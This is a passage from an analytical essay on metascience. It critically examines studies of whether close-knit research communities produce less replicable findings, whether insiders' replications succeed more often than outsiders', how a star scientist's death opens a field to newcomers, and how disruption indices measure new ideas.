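If shared errors had made a claim worthless, it would still match LINCS about half the time by luck. A rate of 26% implies that when the same people wrote all the papers on a claim, they usually reported the effect in the wrong direction. Shared error alone does not explain that. The regression may fit badly at the end of the range, or a large batch of claims from a few papers may have disagreed with LINCS.

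When Danchev and colleagues put all the measures into one model, only support and centralization still clearly predicted replication. The odds ratio for centralization was 0.48 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). At that ratio, moving from the least to the most centralized community would lower a 70% chance of replication to 53%. The odds ratio for social independence fell to 1.88 (0.73 to 4.88), so it was no longer clear whether social independence mattered. The odds ratio for methodological independence fell to 0.83, also with a wide interval.

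This model comes closest to the fair test of premise 4 because it compares claims with similar support. In a related model, widely supported claims were about 45% more likely to replicate if they came from decentralized communities. A claim supported by many papers from a centralized community was only about as likely to replicate as a claim supported by one paper. Duede and Evans's argument predicts this pattern, which is the best single piece of evidence for premise 4.

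However, the model with all the measures cannot show that dominant authors matter more than shared methods. People who write together also tend to use the same techniques and cite the same work, so the measures are hard to separate. This overlap more than doubles the margin of error for social independence. Methods are also the hardest to measure. Danchev and colleagues counted mentions of techniques, but could extract them from the full text of only 38% of the papers and relied on abstracts for the rest. When two causes occur together, a regression tends to attribute more of the effect to the one that was measured better. The effect attributed to centralization may therefore come from shared methods that the abstracts did not mention.

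### 796 claims from one pair of papers

One experiment can measure thousands of genes, so a single paper can contribute hundreds of claims. Danchev and colleagues mention in an appendix that one pair of papers reported 796 of the 2,493 claims. These claims have essentially the same authors, methods and references, so as evidence about how communities work, they are closer to one case than to 796.

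The regressions nevertheless treated each claim as a separate case, which is the same mistake as counting the ten breathing papers as ten independent studies. By the effective-number formula, if the outcomes of the 796 claims had a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, they would carry about as much information as ten independent claims. Other papers also contributed batches of claims. The confidence intervals in the table are therefore probably too narrow, perhaps by a lot.

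Danchev and colleagues tested centralization without the 796 claims. After they adjusted for support and for how much the LINCS results varied, the odds ratio was 0.43, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.65, so the centralization result does not depend on that one pair of papers. They did not run this check for social or methodological independence, which have the largest odds ratios of the measures of overlap.

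The pair may also explain why a second supporting paper seemed to add nothing. It could account for up to 42% of the claims with moderate support, so the replication rate for that group may mostly reflect how these two papers compare with LINCS.

### Which claims outsiders study

In a blog post titled *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman raised a different problem. He suspected that outside laboratories are more interested in replicating results that generalize. Claims with independent support would then replicate more often in LINCS even if collaboration had no effect on accuracy.

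Evans replied that outside laboratories cannot "magically know" which claims are right before they start. He thought it much more likely that the original laboratories refuse to publish results that contradict their own. But outside laboratories don't need to know which claims are right in advance. Suppose half of all claims are true, and one outside laboratory tests each claim. The test confirms 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, and the laboratory publishes only confirmations. Then 80% of the claims with a published outside confirmation are true, compared with 20% of the claims that only the original team has published on. This difference arises because the outside laboratories didn't publish their failures, and it doesn't depend on the original teams' habits.

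Danchev's better reply was that if claims stayed within one group only because outsiders ignored unreliable results, the group's own papers should sometimes conflict, yet they almost never do. This suggests the claims aren't flukes, but it doesn't rule out results that depend on one laboratory's cells or procedures. Those would repeat reliably there and still fail in LINCS. Outsiders who failed to replicate such a result might well drop it without publishing.

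Some sorting seems to take place. Among claims that eventually received high or very high support, the first published paper agreed with LINCS 72% of the time, compared with 60% for claims that never got a second paper. The claims that later received strong support were therefore already more likely to agree with LINCS when only one paper had reported them. This comparison covers support in general, so it doesn't show that outsiders sort claims more than insiders do, but it makes Gelman's explanation more plausible.

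Danchev and colleagues suggest that outsiders also stay away because a close group discourages them. They looked at 295 well-supported claims with some centralization. The community's final centralization averaged 0.62 on the rescaled measure when the first confirmation came from a team that overlapped with the original one, and 0.40 when it came from an independent team. Part of that gap arises because the first two papers count toward the final measure, so an early overlap raises centralization even if it has no effect on who joins later.

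How much Gelman's objection matters depends on how the results are used. A reader deciding whether to believe a claim can use the association without knowing its cause. For example, if outsiders tested the claim and failed to replicate it but didn't report the failure, the reader is still right to doubt it. But a funder who wants to make research more reliable by breaking up close groups needs to know the cause. The journal's reviewers made a similar point, and Danchev and colleagues rewrote parts of the paper to describe associations. The abstract still says that policies favoring decentralized collaboration "will increase the robustness of scientific findings", which the data cannot establish.

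### Claims that software extracted

Belikov and colleagues studied claims that one gene increases or decreases the activity of another. They used claims that two programs, GeneWays and Literome, had extracted from the abstracts of biomedical papers, rather than claims from a curated database. About 95% of what GeneWays extracts is correct, compared with 25% for Literome, which covers many more claims. Belikov and colleagues compared the claims with LINCS experiments in which cells overproduced one gene's product and researchers measured how other genes responded.

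Across all the gene pairs, the literature and LINCS were almost uncorrelated, at 0.048 for GeneWays and −0.004 for Literome. The correlation was higher for the most studied pairs, but still only 0.21 and 0.07. Belikov and colleagues then restricted the main analysis to pairs with a strong effect in LINCS, which left 580 of about 6,800 pairs for GeneWays and 1,090 of about 25,400 for Literome. They defined a strong effect by looking for cutoffs where the published claims on either side differed sharply. This may have built some agreement between the literature and LINCS into the sample, although they report that fixed cutoffs gave similar results.

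Belikov and colleagues trained models to predict whether a claim had the right direction. They scored each model by how often it rated a correct claim above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. On gene pairs left out of the training data, the models scored 0.77 for GeneWays and 0.74 for Literome. The most useful predictor was the size of the cluster of related claims around the pair. They suggest that nearby findings limit what the answer can be, and that researchers are more careful when others work on neighboring questions.

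Claims were also more often right if researchers had studied the pair for longer and if the papers on it belonged to more communities. A community is a set of papers that an algorithm groups together because they share authors, institutions or references. Claims were more often wrong if most of the papers belonged to one community, or if the papers had a high dependency index.

To get a paper's dependency index for authors, Belikov and colleagues calculate what share of the other papers on the same claim each of its authors also wrote, then average those shares. They give an example with three papers, the first by Alice and Bob, the second by Alice and John, and the third by Alice, John and Mary. For the first paper, Alice wrote both of the others and Bob wrote neither, so the index is (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5. For the second, Alice wrote both of the others and John wrote one, so the index is (1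 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. The same calculation works for institutions and references.

The index avoids the weakness of the centralization measure because a closed group of equals gets the highest score, 1. Its negative association with accuracy is therefore useful support for the earlier result. But the models combined many versions of each measure, covering several time periods and types of overlap, so they give no single figure for how much dependence matters.

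In a separate analysis, Belikov and colleagues used the claims about each gene pair to infer its true direction, and did so more accurately for pairs that more communities had studied. The groups were small, with about 179 pairs studied by one community, 45 by two or three, and 37 by four or more. With 37 pairs, a score of 0.75 has a margin of error of roughly 0.16 either way. Belikov and colleagues report much narrower margins because they averaged over many random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Each division reuses the same pairs, so more divisions make the average more stable without adding evidence.

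The comparison also mixes independence with the number of papers. A pair with four communities must have at least four papers, while a pair with one community may have only one. More papers should make the direction easier to infer, even if the extra communities are no more independent than the first. Isolating the effect of independence would require comparing pairs with the same number of papers.

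Belikov and colleagues conclude that collective understanding improves when many scientists study the same question, but suffers when they share approaches and collaborators. Researchers working on the same problem can check one another's answers, as the ATLAS and CMS teams did, and these checks work best when the researchers use different approaches. These data support the first half of the conclusion more firmly than the second, since the size of the surrounding cluster was the strongest predictor. But popular genes may also be easier to study or have larger effects, which would make claims about them more accurate even if the number of scientists studying them made no difference.

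### Where the two studies disagree

Danchev and colleagues found that claims in prominent journals replicated more often, with an odds ratio of 10.8 between the highest and lowest values of journal prominence. Belikov and colleagues found that neither the journal's standing nor the university's helped predict accuracy, and they warn readers against relying on either.

The conflict is milder than those statements suggest. In Danchev and colleagues' model with all the measures, the odds ratio for journal prominence fell to 2.8, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 8.4, so prestige may have had no effect of its own. Danchev and colleagues also measured prestige with a score for the influence of a whole journal, while Belikov and colleagues used one for the influence of its articles. Still, anyone who cites the two studies as confirming each other should mention that they differ on prestige,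 even though both had data on thousands of claims.

### Two studies with one yardstick

In *A cautionary tale from the machine scientist*, a 2022 commentary on the final version of the second study, Amaral points out that some of the same researchers had already reported the result about centralized communities. Of the four people who wrote the two papers, Rzhetsky and Evans worked on both, so by Danchev and colleagues' own measure the papers have a Jaccard coefficient of 0.5 and a social independence of 0.5. Evans also co-wrote the argument that the studies support. Amaral had reviewed the first study for its journal, so some of the outside scrutiny of the two studies came from the same person.

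The second study guards against some errors in the first. It used different claims, collected by software rather than curators, and a different set of LINCS experiments. Even if the curators of the drug database had favored certain groups' findings, that would not explain the result for genes. But both studies rely on LINCS to determine which claims are right.

One weakness of LINCS is that it directly measures only 978 genes and estimates the others with a statistical model. The drug claims concern 9,123 genes, so LINCS estimated the expression of at least 89% of them. If the model is wrong about a gene, it may be wrong in every experiment that involves that gene, in which case repeating the experiments won't average out the error.

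The two studies also used LINCS differently. Danchev and colleagues combined the results from all conditions and used only drug effects that were consistent enough to stand out. Belikov and colleagues, according to their methods description, took the strongest response under any single set of conditions. A gene that responds strongly in one type of cell and slightly in the opposite direction in all the others could therefore count as increasing in one study and decreasing in the other.

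Noise in the LINCS data makes it hard to say how reliable the literature is. Of the drug claims with consistent LINCS effects, 60.4% matched the direction of the effect in LINCS. If LINCS always had the right direction, 60.4% of those claims were right. If LINCS was right only 70% of the time, and its errors were unrelated to the papers' errors, about 76% of the claims were right, because some true claims would fail to match and some false ones would match by chance.

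Noise is less of a threat to the comparison between communities, because random errors in LINCS push every group's replication rate toward 50%. This would hide a difference between close and scattered communities more often than create one. Danchev and colleagues made a related argument to the reviewers, that LINCS can contain errors as long as it is free of the ties that link published studies.

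That defense fails if LINCS is wrong more often about the kinds of claims that close communities make. Suppose a few laboratories specialize in a rare cell type that LINCS does not include. Their papers would share many authors because few people can do the work, and their results might not match LINCS because the cells in LINCS behave differently. Their claims would then look both centralized and unreliable, even if every claim were true of the cells they studied. Loewi's winter frogs posed the same problem. Adjusting for variation within LINCS does not help with conditions that LINCS never tested.

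### A test by another group

*Authorship network bias in meta-analysis* (Rieck, Mupepele and Dormann, 2026) looked for effects of overlapping authors in other fields and without LINCS. It tested whether connected papers report more similar results, and whether correcting for this changes the conclusion of a meta-analysis. Two papers are directly connected if they share an author, and indirectly connected if a chain of such papers links them. The correction gives connected papers less combined weight, much as climate researchers give less weight to models from the same family.

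Rieck and colleagues applied the method to nine published meta-analyses in psychology, biology, ecology and medicine, with 10 to 457 studies each. The correction changed the estimated effects by 0 to 0.25, and most changes were small. It did not alter the conclusion of any meta-analysis. They say the bias appears "small and rare", but stress that they examined only nine cases.

This finding helps balance the gene studies, because it suggests that overlapping authors often distort a field's overall answer very little. One reason is that most papers in the nine meta-analyses had no connection to most of the others. In simulations, Rieck and colleagues found that the bias became serious only if many papers were connected and their results also differed widely. A claim that rests on two or three papers from one group is more vulnerable to bias than a meta-analysis of a hundred studies by mostly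 separate teams.

But like Fanelli and colleagues' study of collaboration, the method compares studies only with one another, so it cannot detect an error that they all share. Despite their problems, the gene studies compared published claims with experiments run by other researchers.

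## Replications by the original authors and by outsiders

Replications test premise 4 without relying on the automated experiments used in the gene studies. If claims hold up less well outside the group that made them, replications should succeed more often when the original authors take part than when outsiders do the work. Reviews in four fields have found this pattern. The reason is harder to establish, and it determines how much a reader should doubt the original claims.

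### Success rates in four fields

A replication team counts as insiders if it includes at least one author of the original study, and as outsiders otherwise. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, randomly sampled 500 psychology articles that used the word "replication" and found that about 340 were actual replications. Most of these succeeded, but outsiders succeeded significantly less often than insiders. Makel and Plucker (2014), in *Facts Are More Important Than Novelty*, found the same in education research. The American Educational Research Association's *Study Details Shortage of Replication in Education Research* (2014) gives the success rates.

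The other two fields are smaller. *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (Garcia, Lovellette and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2019 review of research on how people learn computing, using papers from later years. *Replication Studies* (Liang, Marriott and Purchase, 2026) examined replications in visualization, the study of how people read charts and other graphics.

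| Field | Replications by insiders and outsiders | Insiders succeeded | Outsiders succeeded | Insiders failed | Outsiders failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | about 340 in total | significantly more often | significantly less often | – | – |
| Education | 221 in total | 88.7% in the same publication as the original study, 70.6% in a new one | 54% | – | – |
| Computing education, 2009–2018 | 18 and 36 | 72% | 58% | 22% | 28% |
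| Computing education, 2019–2025 | 35 and 28 | 82% | 60% | 9% | 25% |
| Visualization | 26 and 60 | 57.7% | 43.3% | 3.8% | 23.3% |

The remaining replications had mixed or unclear results. Garcia and colleagues report an 18% failure rate for insiders, but they count three failures among 35 replications, which is 9%. The reviews also define replication broadly. According to Inside Higher Ed, only 28.5% of the education replications repeated the original procedure, and the rest were conceptual replications.

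The differences all point the same way, but the smaller ones are uncertain. In the two computing education reviews combined, insiders succeeded 79% of the time and outsiders 59%, a gap of 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 16. In visualization, the gap in success is 14 points with a margin of 23. The gap in failures is clearer, since insiders reported only one and outsiders 14. If it made no difference who ran the replication, insiders would have so few failures only about one time in 40. That figure overstates the evidence, because the 86 visualization replications come from 51 papers and 15 of them retest a single 1984 study. The psychology and education reviews are also not fully independent of each other, because Makel and Plucker worked on both.

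A more serious problem is that insiders and outsiders choose which claims to test. Outsiders may pick claims they doubt, as Gelman suspected outside laboratories did with gene claims. This choice can greatly affect the success rate. *Psychology, replication & beyond* lists four large projects with success rates from 30% to 77%, a wider gap than any in the table. The project with the highest rate had included some findings because earlier replications had already succeeded.

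The proportion of replications done by insiders also affects how reliable a field appears. Insiders accounted for 9% of 177 replications sampled from several disciplines in *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines*, and a third of the 24 papers in *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026). In computing education, their share rose from 33% to 56% between the two reviews, while the overall success rate rose from 63% to 73%. If their share had stayed at 33%, the success rate would have reached only 68%, so about half of the apparent improvement came from more researchers replicating their own work.

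### Whether outsiders lack skill

Outsiders might fail to replicate a finding because they lack tacit knowledge, as happened to laboratories that tried to copy the TEA laser. If so, experienced outsiders should succeed more often than inexperienced ones, and teams that test the same finding should get noticeably different results.

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the 270 contributors to the Open Science Collaboration (2015) replicated 100 psychology studies. Of the replications of positive results, 36% were statistically significant in the original direction. Replication success had a correlation of −0.10 with the replication team's experience and expertise, and −0.07 with the original team's. The strength of the original evidence was a better predictor, with correlations of −0.33 for the original p-value (results with smaller p-values replicated more often)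 and 0.30 for the original effect size.

With about 100 studies, these correlations have a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so expertise could still help a little. The coordinators had also matched studies with teams that had relevant expertise, which probably left few teams that were badly unprepared. Still, the project makes it unlikely that inexperience caused most of the failures.

*No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* (Protzko and Schooler, 2020) compared teams that had tested the same finding. Protzko and Schooler used five projects in which a total of 100 laboratories followed protocols that the original authors or their allies had approved. They measured expertise by the h-index, which is 10 for a researcher with ten papers that each have at least ten citations. The psychologist Fritz Strack had proposed this measure when he argued that producing an effect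 takes expertise. One of the five projects retested Strack's finding that people find cartoons funnier when a pencil in the mouth makes them smile.

Across four of the projects, the h-index had almost no relationship with the size of the effect. The data are consistent with a difference of at most about 0.05 standard deviations between researchers whose h-indexes differ by ten points. Protzko and Schooler excluded the fifth project from this calculation because it measured its outcome differently, but they found no clear relationship there either.

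However, four of the five effects did not appear in the projects' main analyses. If an effect does not exist, skilled researchers will not find it more often than unskilled ones. The exception was verbal overshadowing, in which describing a face makes people worse at recognizing it later. For this effect, the main analysis found no relationship with the h-index, but an exploratory analysis using the average h-index of each team's authors found a negative slope (p = 0.035). Protzko and Schooler say that this does not support the skill explanation. But the effect is a loss of accuracy, which they record as a negative number, so a negative slope means that teams with more-cited authors found a larger effect. This favors the skill explanation, although a single exploratory result is weak evidence.

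Other large projects give little sign that skill matters much. In the project described in the Center for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated*, some 60 laboratories tested each finding. Half of the findings replicated, and those that failed did so in almost every sample. If success depended on a skill that only some researchers have, more of the laboratories should have found the effects that failed to replicate. Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023), in *Eleven years of student replication projects*, report that students in a graduate methods course succeeded in 49% of 176 replications, about the same rate as the professional teams in SCORE. The students and professionals replicated different studies, so the comparison is rough.

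None of this rules out know-how specific to one laboratory. A researcher can have a high h-index without knowing to keep a wire short, and a detailed protocol may make such knowledge unnecessary. Skill could also matter more in education, where a replication may require someone to teach a course in an unfamiliar way.

### Whether insiders leave their failures unpublished

Authors who fail to repeat their own result have an obvious reason not to publish the failure. If this explains why original authors report higher replication rates than outsiders, the original authors should have many unpublished failures, and the gap should vanish when everyone publishes every attempt.

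The education figures fit this explanation. Insiders succeeded 88.7% of the time when they reported the replication in the same publication as the original study, but 70.6% when they reported it in a new one. The people were largely the same, so skill is unlikely to explain the drop. Authors whose replication fails before they publish can drop the experiment or the whole paper, whereas a later failure concerns a claim already in print. The difference between the two insider rates accounts for about half of the 35-point gap between the higher one and the outsiders' rate.

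Surveys also suggest that many failures go unpublished. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 48% of 73 computing education researchers, or about 35 people, said they had tried and failed to replicate their own results. The two reviews of that field found only seven failures by insiders in 17 years of papers from five leading journals and conferences. Some of the other failures may have been published elsewhere, and some attempts were probably too informal to publish.

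Insiders could plausibly have withheld enough failed replications to produce the gap. Suppose insiders and outsiders both succeed 60% of the time, outsiders publish everything, and insiders publish all their successes. To appear to succeed 82% of the time, insiders would have to withhold about two-thirds of their failures, or 27% of all their replications. In Garcia and colleagues' survey, 29 researchers had carried out an average of 2.66 replications and submitted 1.97 of them, leaving about a quarter unsubmitted. The survey does not show how many of the unsubmitted replications had failed, or how many retested the researchers' own work.

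A survey of biomedical researchers suggests that unpublished failures may not fully explain why original authors report more successful replications than outsiders do. *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* reports that 43% of the 874 participants who had tried to replicate their own published work had failed at least once, compared with 82% of the 880 who had tried to replicate another team's work. Only 36% of the first group had published their latest attempt, but the survey covered unpublished attempts too, so selective publication cannot explain the gap between 43% and 82%. However, participants may have tested other people's work more often, which would give them more chances to fail.

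Insiders' high success rate, whatever its cause, limits how much evidence a successful replication provides. Suppose half of the claims that insiders retest are true, and 88.7% of their replications succeed. Even if every replication of a true claim succeeds, 77% of replications of false claims must succeed too. A success therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at most 1.3. For outsiders, who succeed 54% of the time, the same calculation gives a maximum of 12.5. The real figure is probably lower for outsiders, because they miss some true effects, and may be higher for insiders if more than half of the claims they retest are true.

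### Whether insiders repeat the original error

If a team repeats the same mistake in each new study, its successes should be weak evidence that other teams will succeed. Kunert (2016), in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, tested this with the 100 studies from the Open Science Collaboration. In 44 cases, the original paper had shown the effect more than once, usually with a different design each time. Outside teams replicated 12 of 42 such effects (29%), compared with 22 of 54 effects (41%) that the original paper had shown only once.

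Repeating an effect within a paper did not make outsiders more likely to replicate it. The difference between effects with and without repeats could be due to chance, and the data are compatible with a modest benefit, such as a rise from 41% to 48%. Part of the difference comes from the mix of fields. Social psychology accounted for 69% of the effects with repeats but less than half of the others, and its findings replicated less often in general. In social psychology, the replication rates were 17% with repeats and 32% without. In cognitive psychology, they were 54% and 48%.

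Kunert thinks the best explanation is questionable research practices, such as collecting data until the result becomes significant. This habit can raise the false positive rate from 5% to between 22% and 29%. At 25%, two experiments on an effect that does not exist will both produce a false positive one time in 16, compared with one time in 400 at 5%. The two experiments share this source of error because the same authors run both.

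But other explanations predict the same result. Authors who leave out failed experiments can also produce papers full of successes that outsiders cannot repeat. Protzko and Schooler point out that the original authors might have had a skill that helped in every experiment and that the outside teams lacked. Kunert's result is a good reason not to count repeated experiments in one paper as independent confirmations, but it does not show why they fail to help.

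A flaw in the protocol, such as the quiet room, would instead lead outsiders who copied it to the same wrong result. The Open Science Collaboration's teams used original materials where they could and asked the original authors to review their plans, yet most of their replications failed. Such a flaw therefore cannot explain most of these failures.

Chance and selective publication fit the failures better. Of the 32 original results with p-values below 0.001, 20 replicated, compared with two of the 11 with p-values above 0.04. This would happen if many of the weaker results were flukes that journals chose to publish. But a flaw like the quiet room could explain some of the project's successes, because it can produce a very small p-value in the original study and in every faithful replication.

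In the finance study, authors who returned to the same natural experiments made less robust claims, which is consistent with their repeating earlier errors. But researchers have rarely shown that authors repeated a specific mistake when replicating their own study and that outsiders avoided it.

### Whether insiders run closer copies

Insiders have the original materials and equipment, and often draw on the same kind of participants. Outsiders may change more of the design, deliberately or because they lack information. If this explains the gap in success rates, close replications should succeed more often than loose ones, and outsiders who run close replications should do about as well as insiders. Outsiders' failures would then often show that an effect occurs only under certain conditions, as with Loewi's frogs, without showing that the original result was wrong.

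Liang and colleagues provide the most detailed data on how designs change. They compared each replication with the original on eight aspects, including the task, the procedure, the participants and the analysis, and rated each aspect identical, similar or different. Every replication that collected new data changed at least one aspect besides the data themselves. Most often, researchers kept the task but changed everything else at least somewhat. Nine of these 26 replications (35%) agreed fully with the original, compared with six of the 14 (43%) that also changed the task. The numbers are small but do not show the steady decline in agreement that this explanation predicts.

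Some replications differed so much from the original studies that counting them may have been unfair to outsiders. Ten used a computer model instead of human participants, and four of those contradicted the original result. Even if outsiders ran all ten, excluding these replications would raise the outsiders' success rate only from 43% to 48% and lower their failure rate only from 23% to 20%.

In computing education, direct replications succeeded about as often as conceptual ones across the two reviews (15 of 23, or 65%, compared with 55 of 82, or 67%). The Open Science Collaboration's outsiders copied the original studies much more closely than most researchers do, but only 36% of their replications succeeded, which is lower than any outsiders' rate in the table. They also reported every result, whereas the reviews covered only published ones. This suggests that even the outsiders' rates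 in the table may be too high.

Closeness may still contribute to the gap, because none of these comparisons separates its effect from that of the choice of claims. Failed conceptual replications are also easier to reinterpret, so they may be less likely to be published.

### A study that could separate the explanations

Current evidence suggests that unpublished failures explain the gap between original authors' and outsiders' results better than a general lack of skill among outsiders does. It does not show how much of the gap would remain if researchers published every result. To find out, researchers could draw claims at random from the literature and have the original team and several outside teams test each one. All the teams would preregister their studies by recording the design and analysis before collecting data, and journals would agree in advance to publish every result.

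Each team would run two tests. In one, insiders and outsiders would follow the same protocol, and in the other, each team would design its own test of the claim. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Same protocol | Own design |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders lack skill | Insiders succeed more often | Insiders succeed more often |
| Insiders leave failures unpublished | No gap | No gap |
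| Insiders repeat an error in the protocol | No gap, because everyone copies the error | Insiders succeed more often |
| Insiders run closer copies | No gap | Insiders succeed more often |

The last two rows show the same predicted pattern, so the teams would also have to find out why the outsiders' designs gave different results. They could change one feature at a time. If the breathing exercise stopped working when everyone sat in the same room, the original claim would be wrong. If it worked in the same room but only for first-year students, the claim would be true but too broad. In the first test, an error specific to the insiders' laboratory, such as faulty equipment, would produce the same result as superior skill. To distinguish error from skill, some outside teams could train with the insiders and then run the protocol on their own equipment.

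Such a study would need to be larger than most of those in the table. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 60%, it would need about 80 replications by insiders and 80 by outsiders. It would also need to include authors who doubt their own results, because the insiders' success rate would be misleading again if only confident authors took part.

The projects that Protzko and Schooler analyzed already had common protocols and published every result, but they were not designed to compare insiders with outsiders. A cheaper first step would be to use existing records. *The Replication Database* (Röseler, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 1,239 pairs of original and replication results. It has optional fields for whether an original author took part, whether the replication was published, and how closely it followed the original in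 ten respects, such as instructions and participants. Where contributors have filled these in, researchers could compare insiders and outsiders whose replications followed the originals equally closely, though they would still miss any failures that nobody had submitted.

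## Collaboration networks and new ideas

Premise 5 is that close collaboration narrows the range of what a research community discovers. Researchers can't tell from network models how often this happens in real fields, so they have turned to publication records, which provide one good natural experiment and many correlations.

### After a star scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to a field when it loses a leading figure. It covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. The timing of these deaths had little to do with the state of the science, so the deaths probably caused the later changes in their fields.

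Azoulay and colleagues defined each star's subfields by content. Starting from papers the star had led in the last five years of life, they used a PubMed algorithm to find other papers with similar keywords, titles and abstracts, which produced 3,076 subfields. The algorithm does not use citations or co-authorship, so a subfield could include people who had never met the star. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive, matched on characteristics including the star's age and the number of citations to the starting paper. The estimated effect of a death is the change in the dead star's subfields minus the change in the comparison subfields over the same years. They excluded the star's own papers from the counts.

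After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Co-authors had written about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, though that figure is uncertain. Before the deaths, both groups' output had followed the same trends as in the comparison subfields. The results also held when the star died suddenly and had no chance to arrange a succession.

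The additional papers were unusually influential. Non-collaborators published 38% more papers that reached the top 1% by citations, but no more in the bottom quarter. Most of these authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before, so they were newcomers rather than the star's old rivals. They worked on the subfield's central questions but brought in ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that cited it did not increase.

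Few stars could have directly blocked outsiders. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on grant review panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous leader. In support of this, non-collaborators' output rose by 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited half of the stars and by only 4% after the deaths of the others.

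The star's surviving collaborators may also discourage outsiders. Azoulay and colleagues split the subfields of the more highly cited stars at the median on six characteristics.

| Characteristic of the subfield before the death | Change in non-collaborators' papers where it was low | Change where it was high |
|---|---|---|
| How often a scientist's co-authors also wrote with each other | +14% | +7% |
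| Similarity of the papers' topics | +22% | +7% |
| Share of references that stayed within the subfield | +17% | +10% |
| Editorials by the star's collaborators (a sign that they edited journals) | +16% | +9% |
| Collaborators on NIH grant panels | +14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

Fewer newcomers arrived wherever the remaining scientists were closer or had more control, as premise 5 predicts. But these comparisons are correlations, and close-knit subfields may differ from others in ways unrelated to closeness. The differences in the first three rows are not statistically significant. All six rows are also based on the same subfields, divided in different ways, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between six separate studies.

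The study therefore provides good causal evidence that a dominant scientist deters outsiders, but only suggestive evidence that a close group does. It also does not show that science as a whole gained from the newcomers' arrival. They published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done in other subfields. The subfields that grew most had been slowing down before the star died, and the same star may have contributed a great deal to them earlier. Azoulay and colleagues draw no policy conclusions, partly because control by a few people may help a young field develop shared methods. They also warn that insiders may be more likely to take over from a star in fields that depend on expensive equipment.

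### How researchers measure new ideas

Most other studies of premise 5 use citations to estimate how new a paper's ideas are. One kind of measure identifies unusual combinations of journals in a paper's reference list by comparing how often each pair is cited together against the rate expected by chance. A paper on slow breathing would score as ordinary if it cited journals of education and anxiety research, but as unusual if it also cited a journal of diving medicine.

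This measure is based on what a paper cites, not on what it finds, so a trivial paper with strange sources can score as more unusual than a revolutionary one that cites only the standard literature. The scores for pairs of journals, which set the baseline, also change over time. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) concludes that an earlier finding of declining unusual combinations came partly from these changes, and not only from changes in what scientists cited.

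The second measure, the disruption index, looks at what later papers do. It uses three counts: *F*, the later papers that cite the paper but none of its references; *B*, those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references; and *R*, those that cite at least one reference but not the paper. The index is

(*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

If *F* is 10, *B* is 4 and *R* is 6, the index is 6/20, or 0.3. A score near 1 suggests the paper replaced the work it was based on, while a score near −1 suggests it developed that work. The newcomers' papers in Azoulay and colleagues' study brought in new ideas, but by this measure they were not radically disruptive.

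However, a paper can replace an earlier one as a reference without replacing its ideas. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that researchers cite for many reasons, and that a paper can score 0.33 based on three later papers. They reanalyzed data from a *Science* article that had used the index to argue that scientists become less disruptive with age. The countries with the largest share of papers scoring above zero were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%), compared with 26.9% for China. The ten highest-scoring countries averaged only 1,836 papers each. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect local citation habits, such as replacing well-known foreign references with national ones.

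The argument is strongest against counting every paper that scores above zero as disruptive. Extreme scores seem more informative. In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) found that Nobel Prize-winning papers were more than ten times as likely as ordinary papers to be highly disruptive, and three to six times as likely to strongly develop earlier work.

### Whether disruption has really fallen

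In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. In response, *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, by Vincent Holst and colleagues, attributed the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later work can be counted as citing those references, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum disruption score of 1. Most of the original documents do contain references, but records without them are more common for older papers, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was.

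The two sides still disagree about how much of the decline this explains. The critics write in the title of their *Nature* article that the artefacts "can partially drive" the decline (VUB, 2026). VUB, their university in Brussels, goes further in another announcement and says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) answer in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains significant when they use the critics' own data, index and exclusions. They also say that the critics' dataset contains three times as many papers without references as their own.

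According to INSEAD, the business school that announced their reply in *Nature*, the remaining decline is as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. That gap is smaller than it sounds, because many Nobel-winning papers score little higher on the index than ordinary papers, as Huang and Xie (2026) note in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*.

Park and colleagues also cite nearly 100 studies that found a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists many of them, in fields from physics to radiology. But studies that use versions of one index on similar databases can share errors. For example, the number of papers that cite a paper's references without citing the paper itself (*R*) has grown greatly, which pulls every score toward zero even if new ideas replace old ones as often as ever. Park and colleagues say that some of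 the studies do not use citations at all, and those are better evidence. Even a real decline would only weakly support premise 5, because much besides closeness has changed in science since the 1950s.

### Team size

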